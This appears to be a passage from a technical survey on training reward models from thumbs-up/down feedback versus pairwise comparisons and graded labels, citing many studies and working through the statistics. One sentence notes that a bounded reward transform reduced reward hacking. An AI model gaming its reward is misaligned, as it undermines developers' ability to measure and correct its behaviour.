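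We can estimate how strict users are relative to one another if they rate some of the same answers. Suppose one user gives a thumbs-up to 20% of answers and another to 60%. The first may be stricter, or may ask harder questions and get worse answers. If both rated the same answers, we could tell which. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) makes such overlap a condition for estimating severity at all. In a product, each response usually has one reader, so any overlap has to come from the reward model treating similar questions from different users as alike, which is a much weaker link.

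Where the overlap exists, differences in strictness can affect how models rank. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed 6,312 ratings that 15 trained raters gave to news summaries in an OpenAI project. Three raters were consistently lenient and three others were mostly severe. By raw average rating, a model trained on existing news summaries ranked above the best of the models trained with human feedback. A statistical model of the rating scale reversed that order even without a term for severity, and adding that term changed the rankings more.

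Treating t_u as fixed is a simplification. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) drops the assumption that a rater is equally severe with everyone and at every point in a session. A chatbot user might similarly grow less patient after three bad answers, or judge code more strictly than recipes.

Subtracting each user's average rating removes differences in strictness, but it also removes real dissatisfaction. A user who received ten poor answers and gave ten thumbs-downs would get ten zeros, just like a user who received ten excellent answers and liked them all. Ratings on finer scales are also hard to compare between users. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries score responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and they acknowledge that such scores are less comparable between people than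 rankings are.

### The zero point that comparisons lack

Someone deciding whether to show either of two answers needs to know the threshold for a thumbs-up, even though that threshold makes it harder to tell which answer is better.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, examine a common practice in which a language model writes N responses and the system shows the one with the highest reward. When every response is poor, the user gets the least bad one. The number of unacceptable responses that got through more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. Their remedy is to let annotators reject all the responses. If R is a response's quality minus the prompt's threshold, the chance of choosing response i is

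P(i) = exp(R_i) / (1 + Σ exp(R_j)),

and the 1 in the denominator stands for rejecting everything. With a single response, this is σ(R), the thumbs rule. A thumb is therefore a choice between one answer and no answer.

With the ibuprofen numbers, the nurse rejects both answers 63% of the time, picks A 23% of the time and picks B 14% of the time. The person in a hurry rejects both only 19% of the time. When they do pick one, each picks A 62% of the time. An ordinary preference pair keeps only the 62% figure they share and loses their disagreement over whether the answers are any good. In Rho and Lee's experiments, a reward model trained with the option to reject led to 70% fewer unacceptable responses being shown. Rho and Lee note that HelpSteer2-Preference gave annotators a similar option but excluded the samples in which they used it.

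Developers can easily shift this zero point by rebalancing the data. Suppose 75% of thumbs are up and a developer discards thumbs-ups at random until as many ups as downs remain. Every score falls by ln 3, or about 1.10, so an answer that 75% of people would accept now scores zero. Rho and Lee warn against rebalancing for this reason.

Researchers can also add an artificial zero point to pairwise comparison data. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) call a response good if it would beat a reference response to the same prompt. For harmlessness, the reference is a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". No stock response would work for helpfulness, so they had the model write 64 responses to each prompt and used the 85th percentile of their rewards as the reference value. They then trained on the log of the probability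 of beating the reference, so that a response gains little once it is clearly good enough. Raising that probability from 0.99 to 0.999 makes a response about ten times likelier under the raw reward but only about 1.01 times likelier under theirs. This reduced reward hacking, but the researchers chose the standard, whereas a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down reflects a standard the user actually holds, even if it is unclear.

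Some uses of a reward model don't need a zero point. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. GRPO subtracts the average score for a prompt's group of responses from each response's score, which removes anything that depends only on the prompt. The zero point matters when a system must decide whether to answer, when a developer filters training data by quality, or when someone combines a helpfulness score with a safety score.

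The best side-by-side evidence comes from a study of paintings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, both by grading them from 1 to 5 and by comparing them in pairs. The experts agreed more when comparing, with a Kendall's W (a measure of agreement from 0 to 1) of 0.795, against 0.697 for grades. The advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. But the comparisons alone did not fix the scale of the scores. Two methods of converting them into scores gave results that differed by 0.282 points on average. The difference fell to 0.157 when the researchers anchored both methods to paintings whose grades the experts agreed on. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a much coarser anchor than a five-point grade because it has only two levels.

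People can also compare answers to different questions. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) asked annotators which of two responses better answered its own prompt. For summaries, annotators agreed 62% of the time, compared with 69% when both responses answered the same prompt. For general requests, the figures were 68.8% and 70.1%. Annotators could also rank two responses that had each lost to another response to the same prompt. Because the same person judges both responses, that person's strictness doesn't affect the choice, but the allowance they make for each prompt still does. The method therefore makes prompts comparable but doesn't establish that either answer was acceptable.

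### Three hard cases

Someone who asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi and receives a polite refusal might give it a sincere thumbs-down because it fell below their threshold. Asking the same person to compare the refusal with instructions wouldn't help, because they would pick the instructions. A comparison removes the effect of that threshold but doesn't change what the person counts as quality. If an annotator who follows safety guidelines instead compares two refusals, the better-worded one wins, whether or not refusing was right. With thumbs, the annotator can mark both up if the request was dangerous and both down if it was harmless.

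Comparisons work better than thumbs when a request is impossible to fulfill. For example, a user asks for a summary of a file but forgets to attach it. One response points this out, and another invents a summary. Neither gives the user what they wanted, so b is very low, say −4. With qualities of 1 and 0 and a threshold of 0, the honest response gets a thumbs-up 4.7% of the time and the invented one 1.8% of the time. Detecting that difference would take many ratings, while in a direct comparison the honest response wins 73% of the time. However, the thumbs also show that users left the exchange unhappy, which the comparison misses, and the product might need a clearer upload button. All of this assumes that the user notices the summary is invented.

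Pairwise comparisons and thumbs ratings each lose information when both responses are wrong. Suppose a chatbot is asked for 17 × 23, which is 391, and answers 390 in one response and 500 in another. An annotator may well prefer 390, and training on that preference raises its score exactly as if it were correct. Two thumbs-downs correctly record that both answers are wrong, but not that 390 is closer. That omission probably doesn't matter for arithmetic, but it does matter when one legal letter has one mistake and another has ten.

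### Training on differences

Developers who have a score for every response sometimes convert the scores into pairs before training. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, ask when that helps. In their setting, each prompt x comes with several responses a, each with a numerical reward, such as a human grade. The average reward is

r*(x, a) = f*(x, a) + b*(x),

where f* is a function the learner is able to represent and b* can be anything at all, as long as it depends only on the prompt. One method fits the rewards directly. The other fits the differences between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both use squared error.

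Suppose two answers to a tax question earn 2 and 3, and two poems earn 7 and 8. The difference within each pair is 1, so the gap between tax answers and poems doesn't affect differencing. Direct fitting has to account for that gap, and if it can't represent the gap as a property of the prompt, it will distort f instead, perhaps by giving credit for rhyme. When the learner chooses from a finite list of candidate functions, Lee and colleagues' error bound for direct fitting includes a term for this bias that their bound for differencing lacks.

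For linear models, however, differencing can increase variance. In a simplified version of one of their examples, the reward is θ for an ordinary response and 2θ for a response with some rare feature, which 2% of responses have. Every response provides information about θ under direct fitting, but under differencing only pairs in which exactly one response has the feature do. These are about 4% of pairs, and the rest add only noise. Neither method is therefore better in general. In simulations with no prompt effect, direct fitting did better wherever the relevant contrast between responses appeared at all, but differencing became the better method as the prompt effect grew.

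Lee and colleagues also trained linear scorers on 800 real prompts, with rewards from three existing reward models. Differencing did significantly better with 64 or more labelled responses per prompt. With 512, it reduced regret, the reward lost by not picking the best response, by between 9.7% and 24.0%. Differencing needs more than one rated response per prompt, and users of a product typically rate only one.

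These results apply to thumbs only by analogy, and Lee and colleagues leave the Bradley-Terry model with logistic loss to future work. Subtracting one thumb from another doesn't remove the prompt's influence, because the effect of quality on the chance of a thumbs-up depends on b − t. When the worse response has a quality of 0, one more point of quality raises that chance by 23 percentage points if b − t is 0, but by only 3 points if b − t is −4. In the threshold model, the prompt's influence cancels exactly when one person rates two answers to the same prompt independently and gives exactly one thumbs-up. The chance that it went to A is then σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), as in a comparison. But this method uses only the mixed pairs and discards those with two thumbs-up or two thumbs-down, which show whether the answers were good enough.

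### How often ratings and comparisons disagree

The argument so far rests on the assumption that a person has one opinion of an answer's quality and reports it through either format. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested a similar assumption in *Peering Through Preferences*. They had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, write five responses to each of several thousand instructions. Human annotators and GPT-3.5-Turbo graded single responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared pairs, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then checked whether the response with the higher grade also won the comparison.

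| Outcome | Humans, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Grades tie, comparison has a winner | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Grades differ, comparison is "equal" | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The paper's main finding is that the two formats disagree about 60% of the time. In most of these disagreements, one format gives a tie and the other a winner, and only 14.2% of the human cases are outright reversals. People also disagree with each other within a single format. When Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side said "equal", agreement was 62.7%. Scored the same way, the human grades and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time. The two figures come from somewhat different calculations, but they suggest that much of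 the 60% is ordinary disagreement between people rather than an effect of the format.

The format still has some effect. In one example, annotators comparing two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those grading them marked the denser one down heavily for its density and for not following the instructions. The evaluation format also affected which reward model looked better. When people judged by comparing, using a reward model trained on comparisons to select the best of 64 responses raised the win rate against a stronger model by 11.2 percentage points, while using one trained on grades raised it by 5.3. When people judged by grading, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively. Similarly, in the experiments in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), turning people's scores into rankings typically produced more errors than asking for rankings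 directly, and scoring usually took longer.

Later work has repeated the comparison mostly with language models as judges, and ties again account for much of the disagreement. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) checked single-response ratings against GPT-4's preferences. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated the preferred response higher in only 50.1% of pairs, but equal or higher in 92.6%. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge scoring from 0 to 100 used only about 20 different values, so 67% of pairs tied. Thumbs have only two values, so they should tie even more often. In the 2023 study, about 80% of responses received grades above 4. If those grades counted as thumbs-up and the rest as thumbs-down, two responses picked at random would get the same thumb 68% of the time.

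Language-model judges were less easily distracted when they scored responses individually than when they compared two. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) added distracting features, such as a more assertive tone, to responses. This flipped the judges' preferences in 35% of comparisons, but changed the outcome in only 9% of cases with absolute scores. Part of the difference may come from the coarse scale, since a judge with few scores to choose from often gives both responses the same one. But a second answer also introduces irrelevant differences for the judge to compare, which rating a single answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down avoids.

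## How much a thumb tells compared with a grade or a comparison

A thumbs label has two possible values, so it can carry at most one bit, as much information as a fair coin toss. It carries less when one value is far more common, because the label is then easy to guess in advance. If a share p of the labels are thumbs-ups, the average information per label, known as its entropy, is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p).

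A thumbs-up or thumbs-down label carries 1 bit of information when half the labels are up, 0.72 bits when 80% are up, and 0.29 bits when 95% are up. If only 0.1% are up, as can happen when a developer counts a missing rating as a thumbs-down, each label carries 0.011 bits, so it takes almost 90 labels to provide 1 bit.

A grade can carry more information than a thumb. In the earlier example of 100 responses graded from 1 to 5, each grade carries 2.17 bits. Converting the grades to thumbs leaves 0.88 bits if 3s count as thumbs-up and 0.97 bits if only 4s and 5s do, so either cut-off discards more than half of the information. These figures are upper limits because entropy includes noise as well as opinion. For example, someone who pressed the two buttons at random would produce one bit per label.

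### How precisely thumbs fix a score

Fisher information is more useful to a developer because it measures how precisely the labels determine a response's score. It depends on how much the chance of each label shifts when the score changes slightly. Under the logistic rule, one thumb carries Fisher information of p(1 − p), where p is now the chance that this response gets a thumbs-up. After n labels on the same response, the standard error of its estimated score is about 1/√(n · p(1 − p)).

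At p = 0.5, the information per label is 0.25, and 100 labels give a standard error of 0.20. At p = 0.95, the information per label falls to 0.0475, and 100 labels give a standard error of 0.46. Reducing that to 0.20 would take more than five times as many labels. The logistic curve is almost flat where nearly everyone approves, so another thumbs-up hardly helps to distinguish a good answer from an excellent one.

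The same reasoning lets us compare thumbs with very fine grades. Suppose people could report their opinion of an answer as an exact number, with some Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, and that a thumb records only whether the number cleared a fixed, known threshold. The thumb then keeps 64% of the number's information about the answer's quality if half the thumbs are up, 49% if 80% are up and 22% if 95% are up. Matching 100 exact numbers would take 157, 204 or 447 thumbs, respectively. Real grades have only a few steps and real thresholds vary from person to person, so the true figures will differ, but thumbs should still lose the most information when nearly all of them are up.

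### Ordering two answers

When two answers to a prompt have one thumb each, a developer can rank them only if the thumbs differ. If 80% of thumbs are up and the two thumbs are independent, they differ in 32% of pairs. At 95% up, they differ in 9.5%. The real share is probably lower, because two answers to the same easy prompt tend to get the same thumb.

A direct comparison always ranks two answers, while one person's thumbs rank them only when the thumbs differ. Under the threshold model, thumbs that differ identify the better answer as reliably as a comparison would, so information is lost only when they match. For two answers of similar quality, one comparison gives as much information about their ranking as 1/(p(1 − p)) thumbs split equally between them, where p is the probability of a thumbs-up. That is 4 thumbs when p is 0.5, about 6 when it is 0.8 and 21 when it is 0.95. The information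 from the comparison doesn't change with p, because the level of approval cancels out. These figures apply only to ranking the two answers, not to deciding whether either is acceptable.

Measuring the loss in bits also doesn't show what kind of information is lost. Someone who loved an answer and someone who found it barely adequate both press thumbs-up, so a single label doesn't record how strongly either person felt. Averaging over many people recovers some of this information. If 95% of people accept one answer and 70% accept another, the first is probably better by a wide margin. More labels also make it possible to rank the good answers, but only slowly.

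The reason for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may never be recovered. A reward model can sometimes learn it from which answers got thumbs-downs, but if the inaccurate answers were also the long ones, the labels fit a dislike of errors and a dislike of length equally well.

### When comparing beats scoring

A direct comparison of two things may contain less noise than the difference between their scores, if people compare in some way other than scoring each and subtracting. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* uses this point to reject the argument that fine scores always beat comparisons. That argument relies on the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information to it. Two scores are enough to work out which is higher, so a comparison derived from them cannot contain more information than they do. The argument assumes that people's direct comparisons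 are derived the same way.

To test this, the researchers gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each task had 100 workers, whom the researchers assigned at random to give numbers or to compare items in pairs. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted mistakes. A later version of the work, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), revised several of the figures:

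| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
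| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring in six of the seven tasks. The exception was taglines, which have no correct answer, making this one of the two tasks most like judging a chatbot's answers. For taglines and search results, "error" means that workers disagreed with each other. The revision also weakened the most striking result, lowering the error for scoring distances between cities from 46% in the 2014 version to 20%.

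A comparison still gives less information than an accurate score, so comparisons aren't necessarily better even if they are less noisy. The 2014 paper's main theorem assumes that every item has a fixed quality, that each judgement adds independent Gaussian noise, and that people make many judgements, spread evenly over the items or pairs. Under these assumptions, with n judgements of d items, the smallest achievable squared error per item from scores is σ² · d/n, where σ is the typical noise in one score. The error from comparisons is also proportional to d/n, so collecting more judgements doesn't change which format is better. That depends on how noisy each format is and how widely the items vary in quality.

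The theorem doesn't show how much less noisy comparisons have to be, because it only gives upper and lower limits on their error, and even in the most favourable case the upper limit is 400,000 times the lower one. The paper's advice is to collect a few judgements in each format on questions with known answers and measure the noise, but open-ended chat has few such questions.

When the researchers combined the answers of five workers at a time, comparisons gave lower squared error than scores on the tasks where they were less noisy. The error was about half that of scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and somewhat lower than that of scores for piano notes. For spelling, where the two formats were almost equally noisy, scores did as well or very slightly better (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons ordered the items more accurately in all three tasks.

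These workers gave scores with many possible values, so the experiments don't test thumbs directly. A thumb seems to have the drawbacks of both formats. It depends on the rater's own standard, as a score does, and has only two values, as a comparison does.

### Cases where one format is useless

Jourdan and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities*, constructed examples in which labels on single items give a learner no information and comparisons give it a lot. The learner sees random numbers drawn from a bell curve cut off at −1 and 1, and has to find the curve's centre. A number counts as good if the curve at that point is above a set height. If that height is low enough, every number is good, so the labels add no information beyond the numbers.

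The number closer to the centre wins each comparison. If 0.1 beats 0.5, the centre must lie below their midpoint, 0.3. If 0.3 then beats −0.1, the centre must lie above 0.1. After n comparisons, the remaining error is roughly proportional to 1/n, whereas the error from averaging the numbers shrinks only as 1/√n. The same thing happens if the bar is so high that every number is bad.

They also give an example that favours single labels. In an exponential distribution, small values are always more probable than large ones, so the smaller of two numbers wins every comparison whatever the distribution's rate, and comparisons can't help estimate that rate. Yes-or-no labels show where the probability curve crosses the bar, which narrows the rate to two candidates, and the numbers themselves are enough to choose between them.

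So neither format is better in every case. The proofs assume that the labels are always correct and that the learner knows the exact formula for quality, but nobody has such a formula for chatbot answers. If the labels are noisy as the logistic rule describes, the error again shrinks as 1/√n. The example with all positive labels is still a useful limiting case, because a chatbot with 95% approval is close to it.

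When there is a bar for a thumbs-up but the learner doesn't know where it is, Jourdan and Flammarion pair every item that got a thumbs-up with every item that got a thumbs-down and treat each pair as a comparison. For normal distributions, this keeps the fast 1/n rate. The method needs labels of both kinds, so it fails when every item gets a thumbs-up.

### What finer labels add

Two groups have measured the benefit of recording how much better one response is than another, instead of only which is better. Neither tested thumbs ratings with more than two levels, so their results apply to thumbs only by analogy.

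Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) simulated labels in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. For each pair of responses, a strong reward model supplied the probability that the first was better. They then drew labels at several levels of detail, keeping the average label equal to that probability. If the probability is 0.8, a two-level label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of 0.16. A three-level label, which allows a tie worth 0.5, is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. Its average is also 0.8, but its variance is 0.06.

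They trained two small models on these labels and tested them on RewardBench, whose examples differ from the training data:

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the tie. On examples similar to the training data, both models' accuracy stayed between 93% and 94% regardless of the labels.

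The simulation assumes that finer labels contain less noise, which human annotators might not achieve. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response, but probably few annotators could estimate such a percentage.

A second experiment varied the share of ties while keeping the number of examples fixed. Replacing a quarter of the examples with ties left the Llama model's RewardBench accuracy unchanged and raised the Gemma model's from 83.2% to 84.9%. Larger shares had mixed effects, and training on ties alone left both models below 50%. The clearer benefit was less overconfidence. The Gemma model's cross-entropy loss, measured against the strong model's probabilities, fell from 6.48 to 0.60 when a quarter of the examples were ties. Two thumbs-ups can't replace a tie, because they show that both answers were acceptable but not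 that they were equally good.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used human labels from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which have seven levels from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Developers had already used such labels through heuristics, such as giving strong preferences three times the weight of slight ones. Afsharrad and colleagues instead have the reward model learn cut-points that divide the range of differences between two responses' scores into seven zones, one for each level.

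The accuracy results are mixed. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on each dataset and tested them on two benchmarks. Their main version beat the best of three older rules in seven of the twelve resulting comparisons. They also report one detailed test against plain Bradley-Terry training, which ignores preference strength, using a Llama model trained on HelpSteer2. Mistakes on RewardBench fell from 433 to 282, and the average margin by which the model preferred the wrong response fell from 3.83 to 0.50. Part of the drop in margin may reflect only the scale of the scores, because the new method penalises large cut-points and plain Bradley-Terry training has no cut-points to hold its scores down.

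The model also learned something about strength, predicting the exact level for 29.7% of 448 test pairs and coming within one level for 72.5%. Reward models trained by the older rules, with cut-points fitted afterwards, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%.

Their noise tests show another advantage of many levels. When they moved labels by one level, the average RewardBench score stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, against 0.843 for clean labels, even when every label was moved. A one-level error turns "slightly better" into a tie or "better", but never into "worse". With only two levels, the same error reverses the verdict. Replacing labels at random did more damage, though the model still matched the clean result with 25% of labels replaced and learned something useful at 50%.

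### Grades and comparisons of the same answers

Most studies that evaluate grades against comparisons use different data for each, which makes the results hard to interpret. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem because the annotators who graded the two responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt also chose between them, stated how strongly they preferred one, and wrote down why.

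Preferences correlated strongly (0.90) with the difference in helpfulness grades. Some of that agreement may come from annotators trying to be consistent, since the same people gave the grades first and the preference straight afterwards. Yet in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness grades, annotators still consistently leaned towards one response. Even a five-point scale misses many preferences, and thumbs would miss more because they produce more ties.

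Wang and colleagues then trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench:

| Training labels and method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness grades | 93.0 |
| Comparisons without strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Grades first, then comparisons without strength | 92.7 |
| Grades first, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

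Grades and weighted comparisons did about equally well. Ignoring the strength of preferences lowered the score by 1.2 points, and further training a grade-trained model on unweighted comparisons didn't improve it. A final step that exaggerated the changes made by the last stage of training raised the best result to 94.1. These are small differences on one benchmark, but they suggest that the choice between grading and comparing matters less than whether the training uses the strength of people's opinions. A thumb doesn't record strength, though the study didn't include thumbs.

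The written reasons were less useful. Models trained to write a justification before choosing scored 88.1, while models trained only to name the better response scored 90.0. Wang and colleagues caution that they had only about 6,600 training tasks and that the annotators wrote their reasons in free form.

### Labels per hour

These results are based on the number of labels, but developers pay annotators for their time. By the exchange rates above, thumbs are cheaper for ordering two similar answers only if a comparison costs more than 4 times as much as a thumb at 50% approval, or more than 21 times as much at 95%. A comparison probably costs two or three times as much, because a paid annotator has to read two answers instead of one. Comparisons therefore look like the better purchase for developers who are paying annotators to rank answers.

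In a product, thumbs can provide more information in total than comparisons, because they cost nothing and a company may have thousands of them for every comparison. But the exchange rates overstate the value of those thumbs, because they assume several thumbs on each of the same two answers, and a product usually collects at most one per answer.

The Mechanical Turk workers took 1.4 to 2.3 times as long to complete a task by scoring as by comparing. Those experiments didn't include yes-or-no ratings, so we can only guess how much time a thumb would save.

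People also disagree more when a scale has more levels. In *RLBFF*, Wang and colleagues argue for yes-or-no labels partly because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, and would disagree even more about what separates "concise" from "very concise". Annotators also disagree about how strongly they prefer one response to another. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, their raw agreement was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. It reached 0.878 only after the project filtered the judgements much as it had filtered the HelpSteer2 grades and dropped pairs with no clear winner.

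People grading on a five-point scale can disagree about where to put each of the four boundaries between grades. A yes-or-no label leaves only one boundary to disagree about, though people may still place it very differently.

### Several narrow questions instead of one broad one

A developer who wants to keep yes-or-no labels can ask more than one question about each response. Three answers, on accuracy, clarity and completeness, could provide up to three bits of information, but little more than one if they nearly always agree.

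*RLBFF* tests a version of this idea. Wang and colleagues extracted yes-or-no statements about specific qualities from annotators' comments and trained Llama 3.3 70B to answer "Yes" or "No" when given a prompt, a response and one such quality. The score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". For comparison, they trained one model only on whether the response was helpful overall, and another on preference pairs for the same prompts and responses. They evaluated the models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which mostly test whether a reward model prefers correct answers.

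| Training labels | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no on many specific qualities | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| Yes or no on overall helpfulness | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Preference pairs (Bradley-Terry) | 78.5 | 68.9 |

The overall yes-or-no label did slightly better than the preference pairs, the most favourable result for a thumb-like label in these experiments. But it was much cleaner than a thumb collected in a product, because three annotators had to agree on it.

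The specific labels did better still, although there were few of them. After filtering, each written comment yielded only 1.27 labels on average. At the previous stage, 64.6% of all labels, kept or dropped, were "yes", so each carried about 0.94 bits. The advantage seems to come from telling the model which quality each bit refers to, which an ordinary thumb leaves out, and probably not from having many more bits per response.

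Some of the advantage came from how the model was tested rather than how it was trained. The researchers chose a suitable quality for each part of the benchmarks, such as "correctness of answer" for mathematics. When they used "accuracy of information" for every part, the model scored 81.9 on RM-Bench, still 2 points above the overall-helpfulness model, but 70.9 on JudgeBench, slightly below that model. Their choice of "ethical compliance" for JudgeBench's reasoning problems is also hard to explain, so the selection of qualities may have inflated the result.

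Wang and colleagues also used the specific labels to train a chatbot, Qwen3-32B. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 when a Bradley-Terry model supplied the rewards. The difference can't be attributed to the labels alone, because the reward model in this experiment reasoned at length before each verdict and the Bradley-Terry model did not.

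Few users would answer several questions after every reply. A product could instead ask one narrow question at a time and vary it between users. Each answer would still take one click, and the label would show what the user was judging. Users would have to read the question, though, which a bare thumbs-up button doesn't require.

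## How models are trained on unpaired thumbs

Developers can train a reward model on unpaired thumbs and use its scores to improve the chatbot, or they can skip the reward model and use each thumb to adjust the chatbot's probabilities directly.

### A classifier for thumbs

The usual reward model for thumbs is the scoring model described earlier, trained with the logistic rule and cross-entropy loss. In the standard design that Lambert describes, a small linear layer called the scoring head computes the score from the network's internal representation of the last token.

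*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes a classifier of this kind for the Meta AI chatbot, whose users can attach a heart to a response. Meta added a scoring head to Llama 3 8B and trained it on a million examples to predict whether a response received a heart. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and a 1 for a heart or a 0 for no heart. On 5,000 later conversations, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that a random response with a heart scored higher than a random response without one 85% of the time.

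That figure compares responses to different prompts, so it may partly reflect which topics get hearts. Suppose people give a thumbs-up to 95% of answers about recipes and 40% of answers about tax, and the data contain equal numbers of each. A classifier that used only the topic would reach an AUROC of 0.81. Meta's hearts did cluster in topics such as recommendations and personal writing.

Another of Meta's tests is more convincing on this point. Meta had ten versions of its chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and compared the classifier's average scores with how the rate of hearts changed when real users tried each version. The correlation was 0.95, and topic can't explain it because the prompts were the same. But an average over 10,000 prompts can be accurate even if the individual scores are poor, and Meta found the classifier bad at telling factual responses from non-factual ones.

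Meta also ran a controlled experiment on whether a model trained on single responses can learn to rank two responses to the same prompt. The researchers took Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness pairs, kept one response at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the annotator had chosen it and 0 otherwise. A classifier trained on these labels ranked new pairs only 3% less accurately than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the complete pairs, although it had seen half as many responses. The gap narrowed with more training and was marginal after 100,000 samples.

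A classifier can also use more than two levels of feedback. *WildReward* trains on four, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4), with a method that uses their order but doesn't assume equal steps between them. The model's score is the average of the four levels, weighted by the probability it gives each one. For example, if the probabilities for levels 1 to 4 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the score is 2.9.

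### What rebalancing does to the scores

Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's responses received a heart. A random batch of 128 responses would contain no hearts 88% of the time, so the classifier would learn little from most batches. Meta therefore raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10%.

The classifier then learns the wrong approval rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a thumbs-up for a response are

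odds(up | x, y) = [p(x, y | up) / p(x, y | down)] × [π / (1 − π)],

where π is the overall share of thumbs-ups. Adding or removing examples at random within each group leaves the first factor alone and changes only π. If the share goes from π to π′, every score therefore moves by the same amount,

shift = ln[π′ / (1 − π′)] − ln[π / (1 − π)].

This is a change in the model's intercept, the constant part of its score. Going from 0.1% to 10% gives −2.20 − (−6.91), or 4.71, which multiplies the odds by 111. To correct the scores, one subtracts 4.71 from each before applying the logistic function:

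| Chance the classifier predicts | Chance after correction |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 7.5% |

As expected, Meta's classifier predicted hearts at a higher rate than users gave them. Its average prediction for the baseline chatbot was 2.2% on a fixed set of prompts, while the live rate was about 0.1%.

Like any move of the zero point, the shift leaves the order of the responses unchanged, but it distorts the ratios between their approval rates. If two responses have scores that differ by 1 and uncorrected probabilities of 50% and 73%, the second appears about one and a half times as likely to get a heart. The corrected probabilities are 0.9% and 2.4%, which makes it 2.7 times as likely.

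Medical statisticians have studied the same problem in models that predict a patient's risk of disease. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) tested logistic regression with three ways of balancing the data. According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of one of these techniques, all three made the models strongly overestimate the rarer outcome, and none improved the ranking of patients. Moving the cut-off gave the same balance of missed cases and false alarms. The review adds that a 2025 study found a similar pattern in machine-learning models, and that recalibrating them afterwards did not always fix the problem.

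The simple correction fails when a developer adds synthetic examples of the rare label. SMOTE creates them by interpolating between real ones, which changes what a typical example looks like as well as how many there are. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), subtracting the shift after SMOTE left the AUROC at 0.863 and did not improve calibration. A developer who had a language model write extra "approved" responses would probably have the same problem.

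### The implicit reward and DPO

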